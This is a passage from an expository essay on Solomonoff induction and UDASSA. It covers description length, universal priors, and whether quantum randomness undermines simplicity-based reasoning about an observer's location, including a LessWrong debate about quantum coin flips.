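# Physical randomness and simplicity-based reasoning about where an observer is

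## The question and the tools needed to state it

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction. It ranks explanations of an observer's data by the length of the computer programs that produce those data, giving shorter programs more weight. Some writers have since extended it to the question of where in the world the observer is, by ranking pairs of a universe and a location inside it. Quantum physics complicates both uses, because quantum events look irreducibly random and a typical random record has no description much shorter than itself.

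An observer sends a million photons, one at a time, at a half-silvered mirror. Each photon is equally likely to pass through or bounce off, and the observer writes down a 1 or a 0 for the result. Which program best explains this record, and where in the world does that program place the observer? One program could contain the million digits and print them. Another could treat the digits as flips of a fair coin and assign the record a probability instead of printing it. A third could simulate the laws of physics from the early universe onward, find the observer's notebook in the simulation, and copy out its contents. Comparing these programs requires a common unit, and Solomonoff induction uses the bit.

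### Description length

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a code for that computer. For a fixed universal machine U, an object's description length is the number of bits in a program that makes U produce the object. The length of the shortest such program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Andrei Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

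The digits of π show how this differs from counting symbols. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion of them. All ten digits occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies saves nothing and needs about 40 billion bits, or about 33 billion if it encodes the digits in blocks of three. But if the receiver has a computer, the sender can instead transmit a one-line formula for π and the instruction to stop after ten billion digits.

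A counting argument proves that most strings have no such shortcut. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than the string. With c = 20, this means that the record of a million fair coin flips has less than a one in a million chance of being printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record. A program can always consist of the instruction "print" followed by the string, so a string's complexity exceeds its length by at most a small fixed amount.

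Description lengths can serve as probabilities only if each program marks its own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality states that the sum of 2^(−length) over any collection of such programs is at most 1. Solomonoff's original sum over programs lacked this condition and, as Bédard explains, it diverged, because a machine that ignores the rest of its input and always prints x has infinitely many programs for x, and their weights add up without limit. Levin and Chaitin fixed this in the 1970s. Marking the end adds little length. One code in Bédard's notes, which puts a string's length in front of the string, adds 39 bits to a million-bit record.

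### The universal prior in two forms

Suppose that U receives an endless run of fair coin flips as its program. (These flips belong to the definition and have nothing to do with the observer's photons.) The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

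"Minimal" means that no shorter initial part of p produces x. Without that restriction, the sum would count the same coin flips twice. Given x so far, Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(xy)/M(x) to y coming next.

The other form, which goes back to Leonid Levin, starts from probability distributions. List every distribution ν that a computer can calculate, give each a positive weight w, with larger weights for distributions that have short descriptions, and average:

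ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Strictly, the list must contain every "lower semicomputable" distribution. A computer can approximate the probabilities of such a distribution from below without knowing how close it has come, and the probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs stall partway and print nothing more. This larger class is used because the mixture of all its members is also a member. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a mixture of all computable distributions, by contrast, is not itself computable.

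The programs in the sum for M are deterministic, while the mixture contains probabilities from the start. Even so, mathematicians have known since around 1970 that each form is at most a constant multiple of the other, where the constant does not depend on the data. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved the stronger result that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors, in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011).

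Half of their proof takes only a few lines and shows what happens to randomness. Every program that makes U print something consists of a code I(i), which names a machine T_i, followed by an input p for that machine. The program's length is the sum of the lengths of these parts, so its weight is the product of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) and 2^(−ℓ(p)). If we group the programs by machine, the factor for the code is the same within each group, and the factors for the inputs add up to the probability that T_i, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with x. This is the probability that some distribution ν_i gives to x, and the factor for the code is the weight of ν_i. The sum over programs is therefore a mixture of distributions.

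It follows that each random bit halves the weight in either form. For example, a machine that copies its input to its output will print coin flips when given coin flips, so it represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. Suppose the code for this machine takes 12 bits (an invented figure) and ten flips give 1001011100. In the sum over programs, the relevant program is the 12-bit code followed by the ten digits, which is 22 bits long and has weight 2^(−22). In the mixture, the fair-coin distribution has weight 2^(−12) and gives the sequence a probability of 1/1024, or 2^(−10), so the product is also 2^(−22). The ten flips contribute the same factor of 2^(−10) whether they appear as literal digits in the program or as a probability in the mixture. Other programs also contribute to M, but they can only raise the total.

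### Hypothesis length plus noise bits

The number of bits needed to record an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a fair coin flip takes one bit. Bédard illustrates the rule with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the remaining four, 1/64. Someone reporting the winners of many such races should use a one-bit codeword for the favourite and six-bit codewords for the four outsiders. This takes an average of two bits per race, compared with three for numbering the horses, and no unambiguously decodable code has a lower average.

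Noise bits are the bits needed to state how random events turned out. Their number depends on the hypothesis as well as on the events. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, any sequence of ten flips has ten noise bits. If the hypothesis is that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a sequence of ten heads has only 1.5 noise bits, but a sequence of five heads and five tails has 17.4.

Adding the length of the hypothesis gives the two-part code:

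total = L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. Statisticians who choose the hypothesis with the smallest total call this the minimum description length principle. Paul Vitányi and Ming Li connect it to Bayes' rule in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Written in logarithms, the rule is

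−log P(H|D) = −log P(D|H) − log P(H) + log P(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis. If the prior probability of H is 2^(−L(H)), the hypothesis with the smallest total is therefore the most probable, and each extra bit in either part halves a hypothesis's odds against its rivals.

A theorem in Marcus Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that the universal prior M satisfies M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x) for every lower semicomputable distribution ρ, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest description of ρ. The code length of x under M is therefore at most the length of its two-part code, which is K(ρ) plus the noise bits of x under ρ. For the million photons and the 12-bit fair coin, this bound is 1,000,012 bits.

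The total does not determine how the bits divide between the two parts. A program that lists all million digits has a very long first part and no noise bits, while the fair-coin hypothesis has a tiny first part and a million noise bits, yet their totals are almost equal. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a paper on the statistics of individual objects, points this out. A hypothesis that permits only the data seen can always reach the smallest total, so the aim has to be a simple first part that gives a total almost as small. Much of the later argument about universes and observers concerns bits like these, which move from one part of a description to another without disappearing.

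Two limitations apply throughout. Changing the universal machine changes all complexities by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, but Sterkenburg points out that for a particular record, the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large. The universal prior is also uncomputable, so any figure given for it is an approximation.

### UDASSA: observer-moments and addresses

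Solomonoff induction predicts how a given stream of data will continue, but it doesn't explicitly address who is receiving the data. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the universal prior to that question. Its basic unit is the observer-moment, which is the experience of one observer at one time, treated as a piece of data. The universal prior gives each observer-moment a weight, and the more weight it has, the more an observer should expect to find themselves in it.

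The idea comes from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who set out early versions of it on a mailing list in 1998. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) considered several ways of assigning probabilities to what he called observer-instants. The simplest makes the probability of an observer-instant proportional to the universal prior of the string that encodes it. Dai also considered writing an observer-instant as a pair, a world and an index that picks out one position in it, and using the universal prior of the world alone. He immediately rejected giving every observer-instant its world's full weight, because worlds with many observers would then dominate. He kept open the possibility of dividing each world's weight equally among its observer-instants. This version works only for worlds with finitely many observer-instants, and it is more sensitive to the definition of an observer. Applying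 the prior directly to the observer-instant avoids the need to count observer-instants.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, gave the proposal its usual form in *Summary of UDASSA*. He strongly suspected that most of the weight of observer-moments like ours comes from programs that first generate a universe in which observers evolve and then select one observer for output. He argued that both stages can be short compared with a program that has every detail of an observer's mind written into it. On this picture, an observer-moment is described by a universe and an address, which is the information the program needs to find the observer's data inside that universe. Its description length is the length of the universe program plus the length of the address.

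For people who share a universe, the universe part is the same, so their weights differ only through their addresses. Issa Rice's wiki article *UDASSA* describes a scheme in which each bit of the address halves the region still to search. If one person's address needs k more bits than another's, that person's observer-moment has 2^k times less weight, although nothing in the experience itself is different. Rice finds this hard to accept. According to the same article, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, independently reinvented UDASSA in 2011. By then Dai had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory, which evaluates choices without first assigning probabilities to being one observer or another.

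In the photon experiment, the address must specify one notebook on one planet at one time. It may also need to contain more information, depending on what quantum mechanics describes.

### Amplitudes, the Born rule, collapse and branching

Quantum mechanics represents a physical system by a state, which assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel one another, which probabilities cannot do. Under the Born rule, the probability of observing an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. For a photon at the half-silvered mirror, each of the two outcomes has an amplitude of size 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so a probability of 1/2. A complete record of a million photons has an amplitude of size 2^(−500,000) and hence a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). The Born rule therefore gives the record one million noise bits.

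Between measurements, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so the state at one time fixes the state at every later time. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what happens at a measurement. On the traditional account, the state collapses. One outcome occurs at random, with the probability given by the Born rule, and the other possibilities vanish. A complete history of the universe then consists of a deterministic law plus a very long list of chance results. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, objected that the Copenhagen version of this account does not precisely define when collapse occurs.

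The many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, has no collapse and applies the Schrödinger equation to detectors and observers as well as photons. After a measurement, the state contains one part in which the detector registered a 1 and the observer wrote it down, and another in which both have a 0. The difference between the parts spreads into the surrounding air and light, a process called decoherence, and from then on the parts barely affect each other. These nearly independent histories are called branches. By the end of the experiment there are at least 2^1,000,000 branches, one or more for every possible record, and each contains an observer who takes their own record to be the outcome. Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, describes branching worlds as probably the simplest story to tell around the Schrödinger equation.

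The many-worlds story is simple, but it still has to explain probability, since every outcome occurs. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, calls justifying the probability values a major challenge for many-worlds. Counting branches gives the wrong values. If the mirror lets through two thirds of the light, a single photon still produces one branch for each outcome, so counting branches predicts that it passes through one time in two. Experimenters see it pass through about two times in three, as the squared amplitudes predict.

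One response treats the probability as uncertainty about location. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, build their account on the short period after the branches have separated and before the observer has looked at the detector. During that period the observer could know the entire quantum state and still not know which branch they are in. Sebens and Carroll argue that the observer should assign probabilities by the Born rule rather than treat all branches as equally probable. The observer lacks the sort of information that an address supplies in UDASSA, which is one reason people who rank explanations by description length are interested in many-worlds.

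### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views of what the photon record implies. The one most critical of simplicity priors is that quantum coin flips refute them altogether. Its argument is that the Born rule predicts a record with a complexity of about a million bits, while, as the LessWrong post *Born rule or universal prior?* put it, a prior that favours short programs seems to predict substantially less.

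Others keep the prior and conclude that the best hypothesis is a local predictor, a program that gives probabilities for one observer's data without simulating the universe around the observer. Defenders of universe-plus-address hypotheses, including Finney and Hutter, disagree. Hutter argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) that a theory of the universe cannot predict anything without a description of the observer's place in it.

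The remaining view starts from the observer's state, without assuming a universe. Markus Müller developed it in *Law without law* (2017). According to the summary in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), he represents the state as a binary string and uses algorithmic probability to calculate how likely it is to change into any other state.

Three questions divide these views, and Finney's 2005 message touches on all of them. The most immediate is whether a universe-plus-address hypothesis has to include the results of random events that leave no trace in the observer's data. While the photons hit the mirror, atoms decay in distant stars and radiation scatters off dust between galaxies. If collapse is real, each of these events has a random result, and Finney thought that the program for such a universe would need extra bits for every one.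 The million bits in the notebook would then be a negligible fraction of the total, and a local predictor, which has to account only for the notebook, would be far shorter.

Under many-worlds, the universe program can follow the Schrödinger equation without collapse, so it has no chance results to list. But its output contains every possible record of the results, so the address must specify a branch as well as a place and a time. Finney, who credited the point to Dai, feared that this would make the address enormous. It is therefore disputed whether branching shortens the total description or only moves bits from the program to the address.

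Quantum events might only look random. A pseudorandom sequence passes tests for randomness although a short deterministic program produces it. If such a program determined the result of every quantum event, the million digits would have a short description after all, and so would the results of all the events that nobody observed. Finney saw that a universe with real collapse could then have a small program, but everything that happens in it, including human lives, would follow from a short seed fixed before the big bang. Could quantum randomness come from such a program, and would anything the observer has recorded be evidence for or against it?

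## The view that quantum coin flips refute simplicity priors

The objection comes from two short posts by the user cousin_it on LessWrong, a discussion site. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* appeared on 28 June 2011 and *Born rule or universal prior?* a day later. The earlier post sharpens a point that cousin_it credits to another user, Manfred. Both posts compare how an observer using the universal prior should expect quantum coins to behave with how they actually behave.

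### A thousand heads after a million fair flips

The earlier post describes a world with a single observer, who repeatedly flips a quantum coin. The first million flips look fair, and the observer finds no program that outputs the results and is much shorter than the record itself. The problem is what the observer should believe about the next thousand flips. Under the Born rule, every sequence of a thousand results has the same probability, 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^301.

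The universal prior seems to give a different answer. Any program that fits the data already encodes the million digits, which takes the same number of bits however the record continues. Adding "then a thousand heads" takes a few more bits, while adding a disordered run of the same length takes about a thousand. A thousand heads should therefore be far more probable than a disordered run. cousin_it went further and argued that the hundred or so simplest continuations should together outweigh all the others, no matter how many flips the observer has seen.

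The later post is about how complex the results of the next million flips will be. cousin_it expected the universal prior to predict a complexity far below the million bits predicted by the Born rule, because switching to a more orderly source of digits would add only a small constant to the complexity of a hypothesis.

He also anticipated the defence that, because the fair coin is a computable distribution, it has a place in the universal mixture, so the observer's probabilities should never differ from the fair coin's by more than a constant factor. He replied that the factor should then be detectable in experiments. Real quantum flips pass the known tests for randomness and show no bias towards simple patterns. He concluded that this seems to rule out explaining conscious observations by a simplicity prior, and he named UDASSA as one such attempt.

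### The cost of switching

The argument is correct that the universal prior gives a thousand heads more probability than any particular disordered run. But there are almost 2^1000 disordered runs, and the argument also underestimates how much complexity a switch from disorder to heads adds.

Suppose that the fair-coin hypothesis takes k bits. After n flips, its weight times the probability it gave to the record is 2^(−k−n). A rival hypothesis holds that the coin is fair for the first n flips and lands heads ever after. Its program needs the k bits for the fair coin, a description of the number n, and some further bits, s of them, for the instruction to switch to heads. After the same n flips it stands at 2^(−k−K(n)−s−n). The factor 2^(−n) appears in both, so the cost of the past flips cancels, just as cousin_it said. What remains is

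odds of "heads from here on" against the fair coin = 2^(−K(n)−s).

A commenter on the later post pointed out that K(n) was missing from the argument. A program that switches has to encode when it switches, and the number of bits this takes generally grows with the length of the record.

For a number near a million, the binary digits alone take 20 bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives an upper bound of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant, or about 29 bits. The extra bits mark where the number ends. If we leave out s, the odds for a typical n of this size are between 1 in a million and 1 in 400 million. That is far more than 1 in 10^301, but an observer who flips a thousand more times has no realistic chance of noticing the difference. Nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the fair coin, which spreads it evenly over all possible runs.

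Taking a hundred simple continuations together doesn't change this. The description of each one must specify n, and by Kraft's inequality the weights of the descriptions of the patterns that follow sum to at most 1. All the patterns that begin at flip n therefore have combined odds of at most about 2^(−K(n)).

The inequality also limits how often a fair coin will cause a false alarm. Each head doubles the odds of "heads from here on" relative to the fair coin, so the two hypotheses become equally probable after K(n) + s heads in a row. A fair coin produces such a false alarm, starting at flip n, with probability 2^(−K(n)−s). Summing these probabilities over all n gives the expected number of false alarms in an endless series, which is less than one because the sum of 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1. Someone who saw 29 heads in a row immediately after a million fair flips would have good reason to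 inspect the apparatus anyway.

### The retraction

cousin_it withdrew the argument. The later post now carries a note that a comment by Wei Dai explains why it is wrong.

Several people in the discussion had pointed out that the fair coin is a simple hypothesis even though its results are complex. One gave the example of a record in which every even-numbered digit is 0 and the odd-numbered digits are random. Solomonoff induction comes to predict the zeros confidently, but not the random digits. Another commenter replied that the probability of each million-digit string includes a factor of 2^(−1,000,000), but there are 2^1,000,000 such strings. The hypothesis that quantum mechanics is roughly true therefore keeps its weight when we add up their probabilities. Most of these strings are incompressible, so the observer should expect an incompressible one.

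Some years later cousin_it came back with a doubt about the convergence theorem that people had cited, which applied only in the limit. After a million fair flips, the next ten would probably look fair too, but perhaps the next million would add much less than a million bits of complexity. If so, an observer could flip a coin about as many times as there are bits in a brain, search for short programs that reproduce the result, and treat failure to find one as evidence against the universal prior.

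The reply was to ask what the observer would believe instead. Suppose the observer would switch to the fair-coin hypothesis. Evidence can move an observer from the universal prior to that hypothesis only if the observer gave both some weight from the start. But a mixture of the two is itself a universal prior, so the observer has only updated within a universal prior.

This persuaded cousin_it, who then identified his mistake. He had pictured the universal prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that each print an infinite string. Such a program can store only finitely many coin flips, so it must eventually stop copying stored digits and follow a rule. As the record grows, the total weight of the programs that have not yet reached this point shrinks towards zero, and nothing in the mixture represents a coin that stays random forever.

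The real universal prior also counts programs that print a finite string and then wait for more input. These include the inputs to the copying machine that represents the fair coin, and one can always add another random digit to those inputs.

### Solomonoff's bound on total error

The worry that convergence might come only in the distant future has a numerical answer. Solomonoff published it 14 years after his original theory, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Let μ be the distribution that really generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next symbol and the probability that μ gives to it, and square this difference. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result for the sum over all steps and both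 symbols, whose expected value is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. In a binary record the two symbols contribute equally (apart from the small probability that M gives to the output stopping), so for the probability of heads alone

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

again up to a constant.

If the fair coin takes 10 bits to describe (an invented figure) and we ignore the constant, the squared errors add up to at most about 3.5 over an endless series of flips. Over the first million flips, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.002, so the observer's probability of heads typically lies between 0.498 and 0.502. The expected number of flips at which this probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 350, however long the series.

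The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that if the total is finite, future errors must be small after a sufficiently long time, and it derives bounds that shrink as the record reveals more of μ. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed using a theorem about future errors to settle the doubt about the next million flips, but then dropped the idea. For a fair coin, the theorem gave no better bound after a million flips than before the first.

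A different guarantee holds for every sequence of flips, not just on average. It restates the earlier bound on code length under M. Sterkenburg treats the code length as a predictor's total loss, and a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight. If the fair coin has weight 2^(−10), the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the fair-coin predictor, however many flips there are.

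This explains why experiments do not reveal cousin_it's constant factor. The factor is 2^10, or about a thousand, and it applies once to the entire record rather than biasing each flip.

The guarantee is also only a lower bound. M(x) can't fall below the fair coin's probability by more than the constant factor, but it can be higher by any amount, and for a million heads it is far higher. Such records are rare if the coin is fair. The values of M(x) for all strings of length n add up to at most 1, so the ratio of M(x) to 2^(−n) averages at most 1 over fair flips. The chance that this ratio reaches 1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000.

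### Can a bookmaker exploit the remaining error?

A participant in another LessWrong discussion suspected that small errors could still lead to large losses. In the participant's example, someone flips a fair coin forever and, before each flip, offers a bet that gains 1 point on heads and loses 1.000001 points on tails. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction and accepts whenever its expected gain is positive might accept this losing bet infinitely often.

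For a fixed bet, Solomonoff's bound implies that the answer is no. The agent accepts only if its probability of heads is above 0.50000025. With a total squared error of 3.5, the expected number of flips at which this can happen is finite, at most about 55 trillion. Each acceptance also loses only half a millionth of a point on average, so an agent that accepted the bet on all of a million flips would expect to lose half a point.

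A bookmaker who keeps reducing the margin is harder to rule out. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, although the squares of its terms add up to about 1.64. The agent's errors can shrink in the same way, so that their total is infinite even though the total of their squares is finite. The agent might then accept slightly bad bets forever. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's theorem gives no satisfactory bound on the number of mistaken predictions.

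Hutter proves a bound on the losses themselves, for any series of decisions in which each loss lies between 0 and 1. The square root of the total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) higher for an agent that uses the mixture than for one that knows μ, where w is the weight of μ. For a weight of 2^(−10), this is about 3.7. If winning a bet counts as a loss of 0, losing it as 1 and declining it as about 1/2, then over a million flips an agent that knows the coin is fair and always declines has a total loss of about 500,000. The agent that uses the mixture has an expected total of at most about 505,300, and the maximum percentage difference between them falls as the number of flips grows.

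A bookmaker would also have trouble collecting even this much, because he would need to know the exact probabilities to set the margin just below the agent's error each time, and no computer can calculate them. One participant in the discussion remarked that a bookmaker who adjusted the bets to the agent's behaviour would amount to an environment that could do more than any computer.

### Landmarks and the word "now"

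The estimate of 20 to 29 bits was for a typical number near a million, but some numbers take far fewer bits. One million itself is ten to the sixth power, and if a program can express this in 12 bits, the odds of a switch at exactly that flip rise to about 1 in 4,000. In the discussion, cousin_it raised the extreme case of 3^^^^3, an expression that uses repeated exponentiation to name a number far too large to write out. cousin_it asked whether an observer should expect the Born rule to fail after that many perfectly random flips just because the number is easy to name.

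On this calculation, the observer should take the possibility a little more seriously at that flip than at the flips around it. It is hard to think of a physical reason for this. But the practical effect is small, because few numbers have short descriptions and the limit of one expected false alarm already includes them all.

The commenter who had supplied the missing K(n) also saw that his answer fails if a theory may use the observer's present moment as a basic term, because the theory then no longer has to state n. "Heads from now on" takes the same few bits to state at the tenth flip as at the ten-billionth. If it took 15 bits, its odds would be about 1 in 33,000 before every flip. Each time a tail refuted one version, a new one would replace it, so there would be no upper limit on the number of false alarms.

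Ordinary Solomonoff induction excludes such theories because a program prints its output from the beginning, and nothing in its input marks how far the observer has read. UDASSA allows them because it gives weight to observer-moments, which are strings that end in the present, so a program can pick out the last thousand flips by counting back from the end.

The size of the effect follows roughly from an identity that Hutter proves for a different purpose. For any simple computable function f, the weights 2^(−K(x)) of all the strings x with f(x) = y add up to 2^(−K(y)), within a constant factor. If f gives the length of a string, then all strings of N digits together weigh about 2^(−K(N)). Treat an observer-moment, for simplicity, as a bare record of N flips. There are 2^(N−m) such records that end in m heads. A program can produce any of them from N, m and the N − m free digits, which takes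 about K(N) + K(m) + N − m bits or fewer. The combined weight of these records is therefore at least about 2^(−K(N)−K(m)), and their share of the total is

share of records ending in m heads ≥ about 2^(−K(m)).

Under the Born rule, the share would be 2^(−m). For m = 1,000, K(m) is at most about 17 bits, so UDASSA gives a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000 or more that the last thousand flips were all heads. This bound does not depend on the length of the record, so a long history of fair flips does not lower it. An observer who checked after each of a million blocks of a thousand flips would have given an all-heads block this probability every time, and the probabilities add up to about ten. Kraft's inequality allows this because it limits only the sum over different values of m at one moment.

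So the bias that cousin_it described returns in a weaker form when the prior applies to observer-moments, but it may be too small to detect. A real observer-moment contains sights, sounds and memories as well as coin flips, so a program that fills in heads must also specify which parts of the string record the flips. If this takes 30 bits beyond what the program already needs, the probability falls by another factor of about a billion, and no practical experiment could detect the bias. The theory doesn't determine the number of extra bits, which depends on the universal machine and on how the string encodes experience.

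In an earlier LessWrong exchange about weighting observers by complexity, one side argued that an observer would see HHHHHHHHHH more often than HTTTTHTHTT, because the weights apply to experiences as well as universes. The other side replied that the same reasoning would refute Solomonoff induction, where random processes as a class have a weight comparable to that of deterministic ones. This reply is right about sequences, but it doesn't apply unchanged to observer-moments, because a switch takes K(n) bits in a sequence and only K(m) bits in a moment.

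### How much convergence establishes

Replies to the coin-flip objection rely heavily on the theorem that M converges to the true probabilities. In a chapter dated March 2026, Sterkenburg accepts the theorem but argues that it shows less than its advocates think.

The theorem assumes that the data come from a computable distribution. Sterkenburg regards this as a substantial assumption about nature, and he quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." This worry hardly applies to the quantum coin, because the distribution that gives each result a probability of 1/2 is computable. There may be no short program that prints the results, but the theorem doesn't require one.

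Another difficulty is that nobody can run the predictor. Sterkenburg adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must be uncomputable, and no computable approximation to M is guaranteed to succeed on all of them. An approximation can still predict a fair coin well, but it does so because someone included the fair coin among its hypotheses.

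Sterkenburg's criticism of the link with simplicity matters most for UDASSA. The proof of convergence needs only that the mixture gives positive weight to the true distribution, not that simpler distributions get more weight. A prior that favoured complicated distributions would also converge, provided it left none out. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't clear what Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, adds to the explanation of good prediction.

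Hutter's results offer a partial answer. The bound on total error depends on the prior weight of the true distribution, and Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on the weights 2^(−K(μ)) by more than a constant factor. This supports the claim that simplicity weighting is efficient as well as eventually successful. But the constant depends on the choice of universal machine, and two machines can give arbitrarily different results for a particular record.

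For predicting coin flips, these differences fade as the data accumulate. This does not help UDASSA, because it uses the weights themselves as the probabilities of being one observer or another. Convergence also does not determine which program should supply the fair-coin probabilities. A few lines of code about a coin and a simulation of the entire universe can give identical predictions for the next flip. No number of flips will then distinguish them, so any preference between them has to come from their lengths.

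## The view that the best hypothesis is a local predictor

The coin program is a local predictor, and for predicting a single run of photons it is obviously shorter than a simulation of the universe. It is much less obvious which kind of program is shorter for predicting everything the observer ever sees and hears, including the laboratory, the other people in it and the night sky.

There are several reasons to think a local predictor would still be the best hypothesis, though some of the people who gave them did not hold that view.

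### The noise of a whole universe

If collapse is real, a deterministic program for the universe's history must list the result of every random event, while a local predictor needs only the noise that reached the observer. If L counts the bits in a part of the program and N counts noise bits, then

universe plus address = L(laws) + N(all random events) + L(address)

local predictor = L(predictor) + N(random events that affected the data).

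The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that any particular history of a universe is highly unlikely if truly random events help to determine it. He concludes that physical randomness must be only apparent. The case for a local predictor takes its premise from him, but instead of rejecting true randomness, it rejects the idea that the best hypothesis describes a whole universe.

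We can gauge how much noise is at stake from *Computational capacity of the universe*, in which the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates how much information the observable universe can hold. A system's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states available to it. Lloyd gets about 10^90 bits by supposing that all matter is converted into radiation, which would maximise the number of states. Including gravity raises the figure to about 10^120, although he cautions that an accurate value requires a quantum theory of gravity. He also calculates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, since the big bang.

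These figures are capacities, not counts of random events. The figure of 10^90 may overstate the number of random events, because most matter is far from its maximum entropy, or understate it, because a history includes random results whose traces have since disappeared. If every random event takes at least one elementary operation, at most about 10^120 can have occurred.

Suppose an observer's senses together deliver ten million bits per second (a rough figure for scale). Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime of data is about 2.5 × 10^16 bits. That is smaller than 10^90 by a factor of about 10^73, and a thousandfold error in the assumed rate would hardly matter. Even fewer of those bits are noise, since much of what people see is predictable from what they saw a moment earlier.

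If the universe program must include some 10^90 bits that the local predictor can omit, the laws of physics could not be simple enough to make up the difference. But this argument compares individual programs, whereas the universal prior adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the same data, so whether the local predictor is favored depends on that sum.

### A score based only on the observer's data

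In Solomonoff induction, simulating an outside world raises a program's score only if it shortens the program or improves its predictions of the observer's data.

The LessWrong user Doefevmil drew an extreme conclusion from this in a post called *Solomonoff’s solipsism*. Doefevmil claimed that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to solipsism being false, that is, to anything existing outside one's own mind. Doefevmil reasoned that every hypothesis in the theory is a one-dimensional sequence of states, each with exactly one successor, and such a sequence seems unable to include anyone else.

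Commenters replied that this confuses a hypothesis with its predictions. The predictions are probabilities for sequences, but the hypothesis behind them can be any computable structure. One commenter described a hypothesis that contains general laws, 13.7 billion years of history and the details of one observer's sense organs. Its only prediction about the next symbol might be that it is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Another gave the example of a camera that is about to break in a universe with simple laws. The hypothesis can predict that the camera's data will stop soon even though the universe it describes goes on forever.

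Doefevmil then added the correction that the argument applies to deterministic computing but not to nondeterministic computing, where a machine may have several possible next steps. This doesn't repair the argument because, as one commenter pointed out, both kinds of machine can compute the same functions. A deterministic program can simulate billions of people in its working memory and print the data of only one. And the probability of an outside world can't be zero, because infinitely many programs that model a larger world fit any finite record, and each has some weight.

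Doefevmil fell back on the claim that a larger reality is "an extra add-on" to the theory. This is right about the scoring rule, but it leaves open whether modelling an outside world makes the program shorter. The commenter who had defended large worlds admitted that a simpler model without another reality might exist, but suspected that a general model of the universe plus a fixed-size "you are here" marker would be close to the best possible.

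In a discussion of UDASSA, another LessWrong commenter asked why a large universe with a long address should be simpler than a small universe with a short one. Size alone doesn't add complexity, because a short program can generate a vast universe. The address does get longer, since picking out one of N places takes log₂ N bits. If we take N to be Lloyd's 10^120 elementary operations, this is about 399 bits. If we ignore branches, a smaller world can therefore shorten a plain coordinate by at most about 400 bits.

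It could easily lose more than that elsewhere. A world that consists of one room and one adult has no evolution or childhood to explain what the adult knows, so its program must contain the adult's memories. A local predictor can avoid this by starting with the observer's first sensation, but it must then predict a lifetime of conversations, books and weather without simulating what causes them.

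A commenter on the LessWrong post *solipsism is underrated* pointed out that solipsists would still have to predict everything they observe. A solipsist quantum physicist would need a solipsist version of quantum mechanics and would presumably arrive at much the same laws as everyone else. If so, a good local predictor contains a large part of the physics in the universe program. It can be shorter only by leaving out the address, the initial conditions and the events that nobody sees, and it isn't clear that this makes up for the extra code needed to predict observations without modelling their causes.

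### Does the shortest program simulate a world?

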